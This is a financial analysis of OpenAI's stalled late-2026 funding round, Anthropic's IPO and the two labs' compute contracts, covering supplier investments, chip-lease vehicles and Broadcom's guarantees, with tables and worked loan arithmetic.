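Counting partner sales in full affects OpenAI's reported revenue much more than Anthropic's. It raised OpenAI's figure by about 40%. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters report. Sales through those partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so leaving out the partners' cut would have lowered its total by only about 8%.

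The correction was only a change of method, but it affected the price. At a valuation of $1.4tn, OpenAI was asking investors to pay 20 times its annualised revenue if that revenue was $70bn, but 28 times if it was $50bn. At 20 times the lower figure, it would have been valued at $1tn. The correction also hurt trust. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, described investors as frustrated with how little they could see of OpenAI's underlying finances.

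By 6 November, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to as much as $20bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, or 25 times the corrected annualised revenue. Investors wired the first $11bn that day, according to the Bloomberg report that Deutscher summarised, leaving up to $9bn to raise.

On 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest of its funding round and had given investors more time. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Dina reported that two investors thought it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25tn unless the mood improved quickly.

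Several outlets reported that the round had stalled, but they all relied on that one Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm it. The article's sources were mostly unnamed investors and advisers, and investors who want a lower price benefit from reports that a round is struggling. The reduced target and extended deadline are stronger evidence of weak demand, because a company with eager buyers would not have needed them.

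### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic sold its shares while OpenAI was still looking for investors. Blakeley (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* that Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at about $70 to $78 each. It ended up selling far more shares, at $83 each.

Reports of how much the sale raised range from $81bn to nearly $120bn, depending on what they include. The $81.3bn figure counts only the 980 million shares in the initial offer. IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported $107.3bn, which adds a private sale to seven technology companies, several of them Anthropic's suppliers. The banks running the IPO then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to nearly $120bn. In the table, the share numbers and main totals come from Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), and the other amounts are calculated from the $83 share price.

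| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | Shares (millions) | $bn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial public offer | 980 | 81.3 |
| Banks' option | 147 | 12.2 |
| **Whole public offer** | **1,127** | **93.5** |
| Private sale | 313 | 26.0 |
| **Total** | **1,440** | **119.5** |
| Existing shareholders' part | −24 | −2.0 |
| **Anthropic's part, before fees** | **1,417** | **117.6** |

A higher valuation lets a lab raise more money for a similar share of the company. In May, Anthropic raised $65bn by selling 6.7% of the company at a valuation of $965bn, including the new money. In November, it raised $117.6bn, or 81% more, by selling about 7.8%, based on the $1.5tn valuation at the IPO price.

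The shares have been volatile since. They closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, even though the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, below the IPO price, before recovering to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to about $114 within the first minutes of trading (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

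Some of the recent demand for Anthropic's shares has little to do with its business, because funds that track an index have to buy the stocks in it. MSCI, a large index provider, has added Anthropic to its large-company index, and the shares will join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December.

Anthropic's share price had risen by more than a quarter since its IPO by early December, yet Dina, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had listed at $1.5tn and was then worth $1.4tn. The two valuations probably count different numbers of shares. At the IPO price of $83, $1.5tn implies about 18.1 billion shares. 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company at $1.57tn when the price was $118.86, which implies only 13.2 billion. The larger number probably includes shares that staff and noteholders have a right to receive later. Based on 13.2 billion shares throughout, Anthropic's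 value rose from about $1.1tn at the IPO to $1.4tn at the end of November.

### What a listing changes

A listed lab can sell new shares to almost anyone, at a price the market sets every day. It receives no money when investors trade its existing shares, but a higher share price lets it raise the same amount of cash later by selling a smaller stake. It must also publish regular accounts, which help lenders and rating agencies assess it. Bankers for both OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the largest rating agencies to grant the companies investment-grade ratings after they list.

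Listing does not guarantee an investment-grade rating. Blackstone had expected Anthropic to reach investment grade by the end of 2026, but by late October it was telling investors to expect a rating in the upper part of the junk range. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) reported the same fear on Wall Street four days after the shares began trading. More than $100bn of new cash reduces the risk that Anthropic will miss a payment soon, but it is small beside commitments of about $900bn that stretch to 2045.

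A lab still depends on investors' confidence after it lists its shares, and changes in that confidence become public. A private company can go for months without a new valuation, whereas Anthropic's shares fell by nearly a quarter between their first close and the next week's low. Anthropic had already collected its money by then. If it had planned to sell the shares a week later, it would have had to accept much less or wait.

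### Was it OpenAI or the market?

OpenAI's defenders can point to its fundraising record. Landymore noted that it has usually been able to raise more than it sought since it released ChatGPT in 2022. The $122bn it raised in March was more than Anthropic received from its IPO. Even the first $11bn of its autumn round, though disappointing, exceeded all the cash it burned in 2025.

The autumn was also a bad time to sell shares in any AI company. Investors were worried about the industry's spending and about tougher regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. On 30 October the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.5%.

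The market can't fully explain the stalled round, because Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in the same month. But Anthropic accepted a valuation of $1.5tn, 25% below early expectations of $2tn. OpenAI reduced its asking price by only 11%, from $1.4tn to $1.25tn, even though its losses were far larger. In an IPO, the banks look for a price at which they can sell all the shares. OpenAI set its own price and has so far found buyers for little more than half of what it wanted to sell. The stalled round is therefore good evidence that many investors think $1.25tn is too much, but weak evidence that they wouldn't fund OpenAI at a lower valuation.

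One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic complained to the Financial Times that the two companies' valuations did not deserve to be within 20% of each other. The gap may already be much wider. Private valuations usually include shares that a company has promised to issue later. If OpenAI's asking price of $1.25tn does so, it should be compared with a valuation of Anthropic that also includes them. On that basis, Anthropic was worth about $1.9tn at the end of November, and OpenAI's asking price was 35% lower.

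Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". He expects investors to prefer Anthropic unless OpenAI offers a heavy discount, so an IPO would probably value OpenAI far below $1.25tn. An IPO at that valuation would bring in comparatively little cash and damage the story OpenAI relies on to raise money.

A discount would be less of a disaster than he suggests. OpenAI's valuation before the autumn round was $852bn, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI annualised revenues $20B less than previously signalled* (2026), an AI-written news summary. If that is right, a listing at $1tn would disappoint the newest investors but still leave those who bought at $852bn with a profit. To raise $100bn, OpenAI would have to sell 9.1% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1tn, compared with 7.4% at $1.25tn, which is a tolerable difference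 for a company that needs the money.

Pejic also argued that a huge, sustained rally in Anthropic's shares would have made OpenAI's listing easier, and that their more ordinary performance had made it harder. On the morning his article appeared, the shares were trading at least a third above the IPO price. A few weeks of gains are not a sustained rally, but if they last, OpenAI's prospects should improve by his reasoning.

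OpenAI can wait for investors' confidence to return, because the $9bn it had yet to raise would cover less than three months of its forecast cash burn for 2027. But it needs that confidence back well before the autumn of 2028, since a lab has little bargaining power when its cash is nearly gone.

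## What have the labs promised to pay for compute, and how firm are the promises?

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed compute contracts with a face value of about $1.4tn. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4bn for OpenAI and $671.5bn for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, had $70.9bn.

These totals count every contract at its full stated value, even when that value is only an upper limit on spending. A lab's actual obligation depends on what it must pay if it backs out.

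### Targets, contracts and leases

The table runs from the loosest kind of promise to the firmest.

| Kind of promise | What the lab owes if it changes its mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending target | Nothing | OpenAI's plan to spend about $600bn by 2030 |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025 |
| Contract cancellable on notice | Payments until the notice runs out | Anthropic and xAI, up to $120.5bn |
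| Take-or-pay minimum | Whatever part of the minimum it has not spent | Anthropic and Google, at least $121.3bn |
| Non-cancellable lease | All the remaining rent | Anthropic and Broadcom, $161.2bn |

In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A letter of intent records that two companies hope to reach a deal, and two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement. Even a signed deal can be hard to value from its announcement. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had bought "multiple gigawatts" of capacity using Google's AI chips, called TPUs, but gave no price.

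Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If a lab promises to spend at least $10bn and uses only $6bn of compute, it still owes the other $4bn, called a true-up. A lease also commits the lab to particular equipment, so the lab keeps paying for those chips even if much better ones come out.

Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

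### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's largest contracts grew between its confidential draft prospectus in September and its public filings in October and November. The September figures below come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. The later figures come from Sean and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | September draft, $bn | Later filings, $bn | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
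|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 111.1 | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | at least 31.4 | at least 44.9 | mid-2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | – | – | Only if one side defaults |
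| xAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The xAI contracts look about as large as Google's, but they bind Anthropic far less. The first deal, in May 2026, was for $1.25bn a month, or nearly $45bn over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic then bought more capacity, and it will pay about $3.1bn a month once xAI has delivered all of it, which is expected in December. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027.

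If Anthropic gave notice as soon as those periods ended, it would be free of the contracts by about the end of June 2027. Even if it paid the full monthly rate from October 2026, it would have spent about $28bn by then, less than a quarter of the $120.5bn maximum. The full rate is $37bn a year, more than the combined minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Sean averaged at about $34bn a year. One of Anthropic's biggest bills is therefore also one of the easiest to cancel, but xAI, a competitor, can also give 90 days' notice.

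The minimums for the three cloud companies and the Broadcom leases add up to $437bn, just under half of Anthropic's $900.9bn total. AIStockWire similarly classes $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. Some of the other half may also be firm, because it includes many data-centre leases and Anthropic can terminate only some of them. Other leases take effect only if the landlord obtains financing or permits.

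Anthropic may never owe some of the $900.9bn, but the total also leaves out a large purchase that it will probably have to pay for. The company has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125bn to $150bn. It excludes this estimate from its table of obligations because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

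### Why Anthropic's total rose from $518bn to $901bn

In its September draft, Anthropic put its planned spending with six partners at $518bn or more. The five September figures in the table, plus just over $20bn for the chipmaker AMD, come to $518bn, so the total combines minimums Anthropic must pay with a maximum it can avoid. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for $413.7bn, or 80% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

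The total then changed several times in a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described an October draft with a compute bill of up to $750bn. That included up to $86bn for Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, and up to $150bn for capacity still under negotiation. When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, Forlini calculated a total of $542bn to $567bn by adding the estimate for future TPU capacity to $417bn of other deals. A week later, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4bn, excluding the TPU estimate, and on 10 November it raised that figure to $900.9bn.

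Some of the increase from $518bn to $895bn reflects new business. The Google, Microsoft and xAI contracts grew by about $60bn between the September draft and the November filings, but that is only 16% of the $377bn increase. Nscale and Lambda could account for up to another $86bn.

Much of the rest probably comes from counting more kinds of contract. The November total covers all suppliers rather than six partners, and Rijo reported that it includes deals signed after 30 September. It also includes an estimated $451.2bn of payments on leases that had not begun by that date. Some of these contracts last much longer than the roughly ten years covered by the September figure. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site in the filings of TeraWulf, a data-centre company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run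 Through 2045* (2026) also warned that the two totals cover different periods.

Anthropic therefore did not take on $377bn of new obligations in five weeks, but its commitments have grown very quickly over a longer period. AIStockWire traced $245bn of commitments that the company signed or amended after June. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributed the rush to demand that Anthropic had not expected for two of its AI agent products, Claude Code and Cowork.

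### When Anthropic has to pay

In its 2 November filing, Anthropic expected $69.8bn of its commitments to fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, $447.5bn by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest by 2045. EconoTimes reported slightly higher figures from the 10 November filing. The table assumes that the amount due by 2030 includes the first year. The yearly averages use the later filing.

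| Period | 2 November filing, $bn | 10 November filing, $bn | Average per year, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 | 30 |
| **Total** | **895.4** | **900.9** | |

Anthropic's payments are heaviest between late 2027 and the end of 2030, averaging about $117bn a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68bn a year, so current sales wouldn't cover those payments.

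The average falls sharply after 2030, but Anthropic's actual spending probably won't, because the table includes only signed contracts. Anthropic typically secures compute 12 to 18 months before it is available, and it will need newer chips in the 2030s. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute than it has signed for.

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how he decides how much compute to buy. Customers may go to competitors if Anthropic buys too little, and it may not earn enough to pay if it buys too much. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it tries to sign only contracts it could afford if growth were worse than in about nine out of ten scenarios. That would be a cautious rule, but Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since then and has not published the forecast behind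 them, so outsiders cannot check whether it still follows the rule.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has not published its contracts, so its commitments are known only from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The breakdown below uses AIStockWire's figures. Amazon's line is its $248bn from both labs minus Anthropic's $110bn.

| Supplier to OpenAI | Face value, $bn | Cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
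| Oracle | about 300 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | 250 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | about 138 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | 42.4 | Partly cancellable |
| **Total** | **730.4** | |

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which make up 94% of the total. They might be as strict as Anthropic's contract with Google or as loose as its contract with xAI. A lab that could leave on 90 days' notice would be in a very different position from one that owed $688bn regardless.

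OpenAI's own accounts listed about $665bn of purchase commitments on 31 March 2026, about 9% less than AIStockWire's total. The difference could come from later contracts, payments already made or upper limits that AIStockWire counted in full. The two figures are close enough to suggest that OpenAI regards most of these deals as contractual obligations rather than plans, but they don't show how much it would cost OpenAI to exit them.

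The $730.4bn excludes OpenAI's chip deals. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of systems from Nvidia, 6 gigawatts from AMD and 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom. Adding these chips' estimated price to the cloud contracts could count the same spending twice. For instance, if Oracle buys Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI, OpenAI pays for them through its rent.

Totals for the whole industry have similar problems. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller companies and also sells capacity to the labs, so the same chips can appear in two contracts. AIStockWire therefore excludes $201bn of data-centre leases from its $1.57tn total.

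### OpenAI's spending plans: $1.4tn, $600bn and $856bn

Public totals for OpenAI's compute spending have changed much more than its contracts have. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years. The table compares that figure with the February 2026 target and the plan in the leaked July presentation. No later total was public by early December.

| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
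|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4tn | eight years | $175bn |
| February 2026 | about $600bn | to 2030 | about $120bn |
| July 2026 | about $856bn | 2026 to 2030 | about $171bn |

Much of the drop from $1.4tn to $600bn came from the $600bn figure covering a shorter period. The yearly average fell by about a third. By July the average was nearly back to its 2025 level, although OpenAI had presented the February target as a sign of moderation.

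The averages are rough because OpenAI will probably spend more in later years. The July figure also includes infrastructure, which may explain some of the 43% increase, as Stan cautioned.

None of the three totals is the amount OpenAI legally owes. Its $665bn of purchase commitments in March exceeded the $600bn it had planned to spend by 2030, probably because some of the contracts run beyond that year. OpenAI can lower a target by announcing a new one, but it can reduce a purchase commitment only if it has a right to cancel or the supplier agrees to renegotiate.

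### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several companies that sell compute to the labs also invest in them. Amazon bought $5bn of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026, the month Anthropic promised to spend at least $110bn with Amazon. Amazon will provide up to $15bn more, in $5bn steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for using Amazon's compute. Google bought about $10bn of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20bn more.

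The table compares what suppliers have recently invested or offered with what Anthropic has agreed to buy from them. The figure for Microsoft's investment comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the percentages are calculated from the other columns.

| Supplier | Invested or offered, $bn | Anthropic's purchases, $bn | Investment as share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 20 | at least 110.0 | 18% |
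| Google | up to 30 | at least 121.3 | 25% |
| Microsoft | up to 5 | at least 44.9 | 11% |
| AMD | up to 5 | more than 20 | under 25% |
| Broadcom | up to 42 | 161.2 | 26% |
| **Total** | **up to 102** | **about 457** | **22%** |

These figures leave out older investments and the $26bn private share sale alongside Anthropic's IPO. If all $26bn had come from these five suppliers, their share would rise to 28%. Google's further funding could shrink by up to $10bn if Google bought shares alongside the IPO.

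Broadcom's arrangement is the most direct, because Broadcom never hands over any cash. Anthropic can pay up to $42bn of its chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay Broadcom later. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. At that rate, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow into a debt of $1.56.

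Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2bn on older interest-free loans, while Amazon owes Anthropic money under their commercial agreements. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under those agreements, Zinner explained.

OpenAI has similar ties to three investors in its March 2026 funding round. Microsoft and Amazon sell it cloud services, and Nvidia makes many of the chips those services run on. The terms linking the investments to OpenAI's purchases are mostly private.

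In AMD's deal with OpenAI, by contrast, the customer receives a stake in the supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. The shares would become available in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets. This is like a discount on the chips, given in shares.

### One dollar in two sets of accounts

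Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's compute, which costs Amazon 70 cents to supply.

| Step | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys $1 of shares | $1 less cash, $1 more investments, no expense | $1 more cash, no revenue |
| Anthropic buys $1 of compute | $1 of revenue, 70 cents of costs, 30 cents of profit | $1 less cash, $1 of costs |
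| **Result** | **70 cents less cash, a $1 investment and 30 cents of profit** | **No change in cash and a $1 loss, before any sales** |

Amazon has reported a sale and a profit, even though it has less cash than when it started. All the entries follow normal accounting rules. The dollar of revenue is evidence that Amazon supplied compute, but not that anyone outside the two companies was willing to pay for it.

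Anthropic brings in outside money if it uses the compute to serve paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned about $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. At that average, a dollar from Amazon spent on compute would bring in $2 from customers, enough to buy the next dollar of compute without Amazon's help. Compute used for research would earn nothing until a new model went on sale.

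A rise in Anthropic's value also increases the value of its outstanding convertible notes, all of which Amazon holds. Amazon then records a gain and Anthropic records a charge. On 30 September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2bn and Anthropic valued them at $130.5bn, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic, including shares, at $238.7bn, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

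### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. They mainly object that investors and suppliers treat the resulting sales as evidence of demand and then pay for more data centres. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent customers money to buy their products. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the future sales.

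Demand from the labs makes up a large part of some suppliers' order books. Sean calculated that Anthropic's $110bn commitment equals about 19% of the roughly $578bn that customers had promised to spend with Amazon's cloud business at the end of September. If OpenAI's contract also counts in full, the two labs could account for as much as 43%. An order book that depends on two Amazon-funded labs for nearly half its value looks much riskier than one of the same size spread across thousands of unrelated companies.

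Shareholders in the suppliers can't always see this dependence. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 financial or supply relationships, of which both sides disclosed only four by name. Google's parent, Alphabet, referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". Akamai, a cloud company, named Anthropic as the customer for an $11.6bn contract that does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

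Defenders of the deals reply that the data centres are real and that customers are using them. The evidence for this is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Zinner noted that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from roughly double its revenue in early 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, it paid extra for $5.0bn of compute at short notice, which it would have had no reason to do if its existing capacity were idle. Its suppliers have offered to fund only about a fifth of what it has agreed to buy from them, so most of the money must come from elsewhere.

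OpenAI's suppliers rely more heavily on investors' money. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than its own total revenue. OpenAI used the compute, but a lab's use of compute while investors are paying for it doesn't prove that its customers will eventually cover the cost.

The criticism therefore applies weakly to Anthropic's current demand, more strongly to OpenAI's, and most strongly to capacity that neither lab will need for years. High use in 2026 is poor evidence that customers will want several times as much compute in 2030. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers while its own customers can leave at any time.

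Supplier funding may also be hardest to get when a lab most needs it. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Google can delay some of the $20bn it has offered, but Anthropic would still owe Google the full $121.3bn minimum. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far.

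## Who borrows to build the data centres, and how do the leases work?

The labs' landlords and suppliers do most of the borrowing. This is how OpenAI could have no debt and almost no capital spending in early 2026, despite about $665bn of purchase commitments. The suppliers and their lenders must pay for chips and buildings long before OpenAI pays to use them.

Developers can raise the money to build a data centre because a lab has signed a contract. Global Data Center Hub compared this to a shop chain signing a 20-year lease in a mall before it is built. The developer takes the lease to a bank, borrows the construction money and repays it out of the rent. The chain gets its shop without taking out a loan, but it must pay the rent even if few customers come.

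Anthropic increasingly leases its buildings and chips separately, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Different companies borrow to pay for the buildings and the chips, so one data centre can depend on two sets of loans.

### The company that owns Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, investors agreed to finance more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a separate company set up to borrow, buy an asset and lease it out. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, formed it, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The deal works as follows, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026):

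1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. The vehicle borrows up to $34.5bn on the strength of that lease.
3. It buys the chips and draws the loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so that its debt never gets far ahead of the equipment it owns.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. If that doesn't raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to a limit.

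The table shows the order of repayment, starting with the senior lenders. The details of the equity and the types of buyer come from 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, a Chinese account of the deal.

| Layer | $bn | Return | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior notes (banks) | 6.0 | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 senior notes (insurers and other institutions) | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
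| B junior notes | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |
| Equity (Atlas SP) | 0.8 | Whatever is left | No |

If the rent and the value of the chips don't cover the debt, Atlas SP loses its money first, followed by the junior lenders. Together they provided $5.3bn, or 15% of the funding. Broadcom bears most of any further loss, so the senior lenders are at serious risk only if Broadcom can't pay. Google collects its money when the vehicle buys the chips, so it has little at stake in this deal beyond its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic has to keep paying for five years, even if much better chips come out in the second year.

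Press reports put Broadcom's guarantee at $30bn to $31bn. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* pointed out that Broadcom's June quarterly report gives a maximum of $29bn. US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover by selling the chips. The $29bn is slightly less than the $30bn of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of that debt before the last chips arrive.

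Several firms have more than one role in the deal. Apollo's insurance company, Athene, bought senior notes from a vehicle that another part of Apollo owns. Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom and also lent money to participating investors. 张, citing the Financial Times, reported that some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts beforehand. They could still judge Broadcom's finances, so the low interest rate on the senior notes is weak evidence that lenders trusted Anthropic.

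### What the rent has to cover

Suppose the vehicle borrows $35bn at 7% and repays it in five equal annual payments. The standard formula for such a loan is:

annual payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

If the vehicle repays $35bn in equal annual instalments over five years at 7% interest, each instalment is 35 × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07^−5), or about $8.5bn. It pays $42.7bn in total, of which $7.7bn is interest.

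| Year | Payment, $bn | Interest, $bn | Debt repaid, $bn | Debt left, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0 |

The 7% rate and the equal annual payments are assumptions. The five-year term matches the lease and 张's report that the vehicle will repay its senior notes in full over five years. If the A1 notes pay about 5%, the average rate across all three layers is roughly 6%, which would reduce the annual payment to $8.3bn. The real payments will start lower because the chips arrive in stages. The rent must also include some return for Atlas SP.

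The length of the loan affects annual repayments much more than the interest rate does. At 7% interest, repaying $35bn would cost $13.3bn a year over three years, or $5.0bn a year over ten. Chips are expensive to rent mainly because lenders want their money back before the equipment is out of date.

Broadcom's guarantee therefore reduces the rent only modestly. If the whole $35bn carried the junior notes' 8.5% rate, the annual payment would be $8.9bn, about $0.6bn more than at 6%. Part of that difference is due to the senior notes ranking first for repayment, not to the guarantee. The guarantee probably did more to increase the size of the loan, because it let cautious lenders such as insurers take part.

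### How much can Broadcom guarantee?

On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, Broadcom and four financial firms announced a $63bn vehicle to finance more of Anthropic's chips, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, whose holders have the first claim on the chips. Only Blackstone has so far committed to the second-lien debt, which is repaid after the first-lien debt. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the company's role as "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt. This protects the first-lien lenders if the used chips are worth too little to repay them.

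If all $63bn were debt on the terms assumed above, the rent would have to cover about $15.4bn a year. The two vehicles together would then cost Anthropic almost $24bn a year, more than a third of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The companies did not disclose how much of the $63bn Broadcom is supporting, according to 杨's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. Earlier in October, the site had reported a plan for $42bn of senior debt relying on Broadcom's credit and $18bn of junior debt. If Broadcom backs $42bn here and $29bn in the other vehicle, it has promised to cover up to $71bn.

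That is a lot even for Broadcom, which had $65bn of debt and $19.6bn of cash on 3 May. The rating agency S&P judged that the guarantee for the $35bn vehicle would weaken Broadcom's credit slightly. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was reportedly still wary of giving such guarantees. He changed his mind partly because Nvidia was already using its own finances to help customers buy chips. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500bn for AI construction.

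Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier labs by 2028. That could mean up to $700bn of chip purchases, according to 张. If Broadcom guaranteed 85% of the funding, as it did for the $35bn vehicle, its guarantees would total nearly $600bn, less whatever the labs had repaid by then. Lenders seem unlikely to treat a guarantee of that size as safe, so Broadcom will have to guarantee a smaller share of each deal or the plan will have to shrink.

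Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. That would cover about a third of a $125.2bn five-year lease. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom may bring in a partner to provide the financing. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more.

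The notes suit a fast-growing company that wants to defer rent, but they would help Anthropic least in a crisis. Rijo reported that notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. At 13%, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.90. Certain defaults could also make much of the lease payable at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

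### Cloud companies that borrow against a lab's contract

A cloud company can also borrow, buy the chips itself and sell the computing to a lab. Suppose a lab agrees to pay the company $3bn a year for five years, and running the data centre costs $1bn a year. That leaves $2bn a year to cover debt payments. Lenders want a margin for error, so they require $1.30 of this income for every dollar of debt payments, which limits the payments to about $1.54bn a year. At 9% interest over five years, the company can borrow $6.0bn. With a three-year contract and loan, it could borrow only $3.9bn.

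This is why suppliers press labs for long contracts with fixed minimum payments. A supplier could borrow very little against a contract that the lab could cancel on 90 days' notice, however large the contract's face value.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has borrowed heavily in this way. In July 2025, it arranged a $2.6bn loan through a subsidiary to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. The interest rate was four percentage points above the benchmark for dollar loans. The lenders have a claim on the equipment and on the income from the contract. If OpenAI stopped paying, they would depend on CoreWeave finding another customer for the chips.

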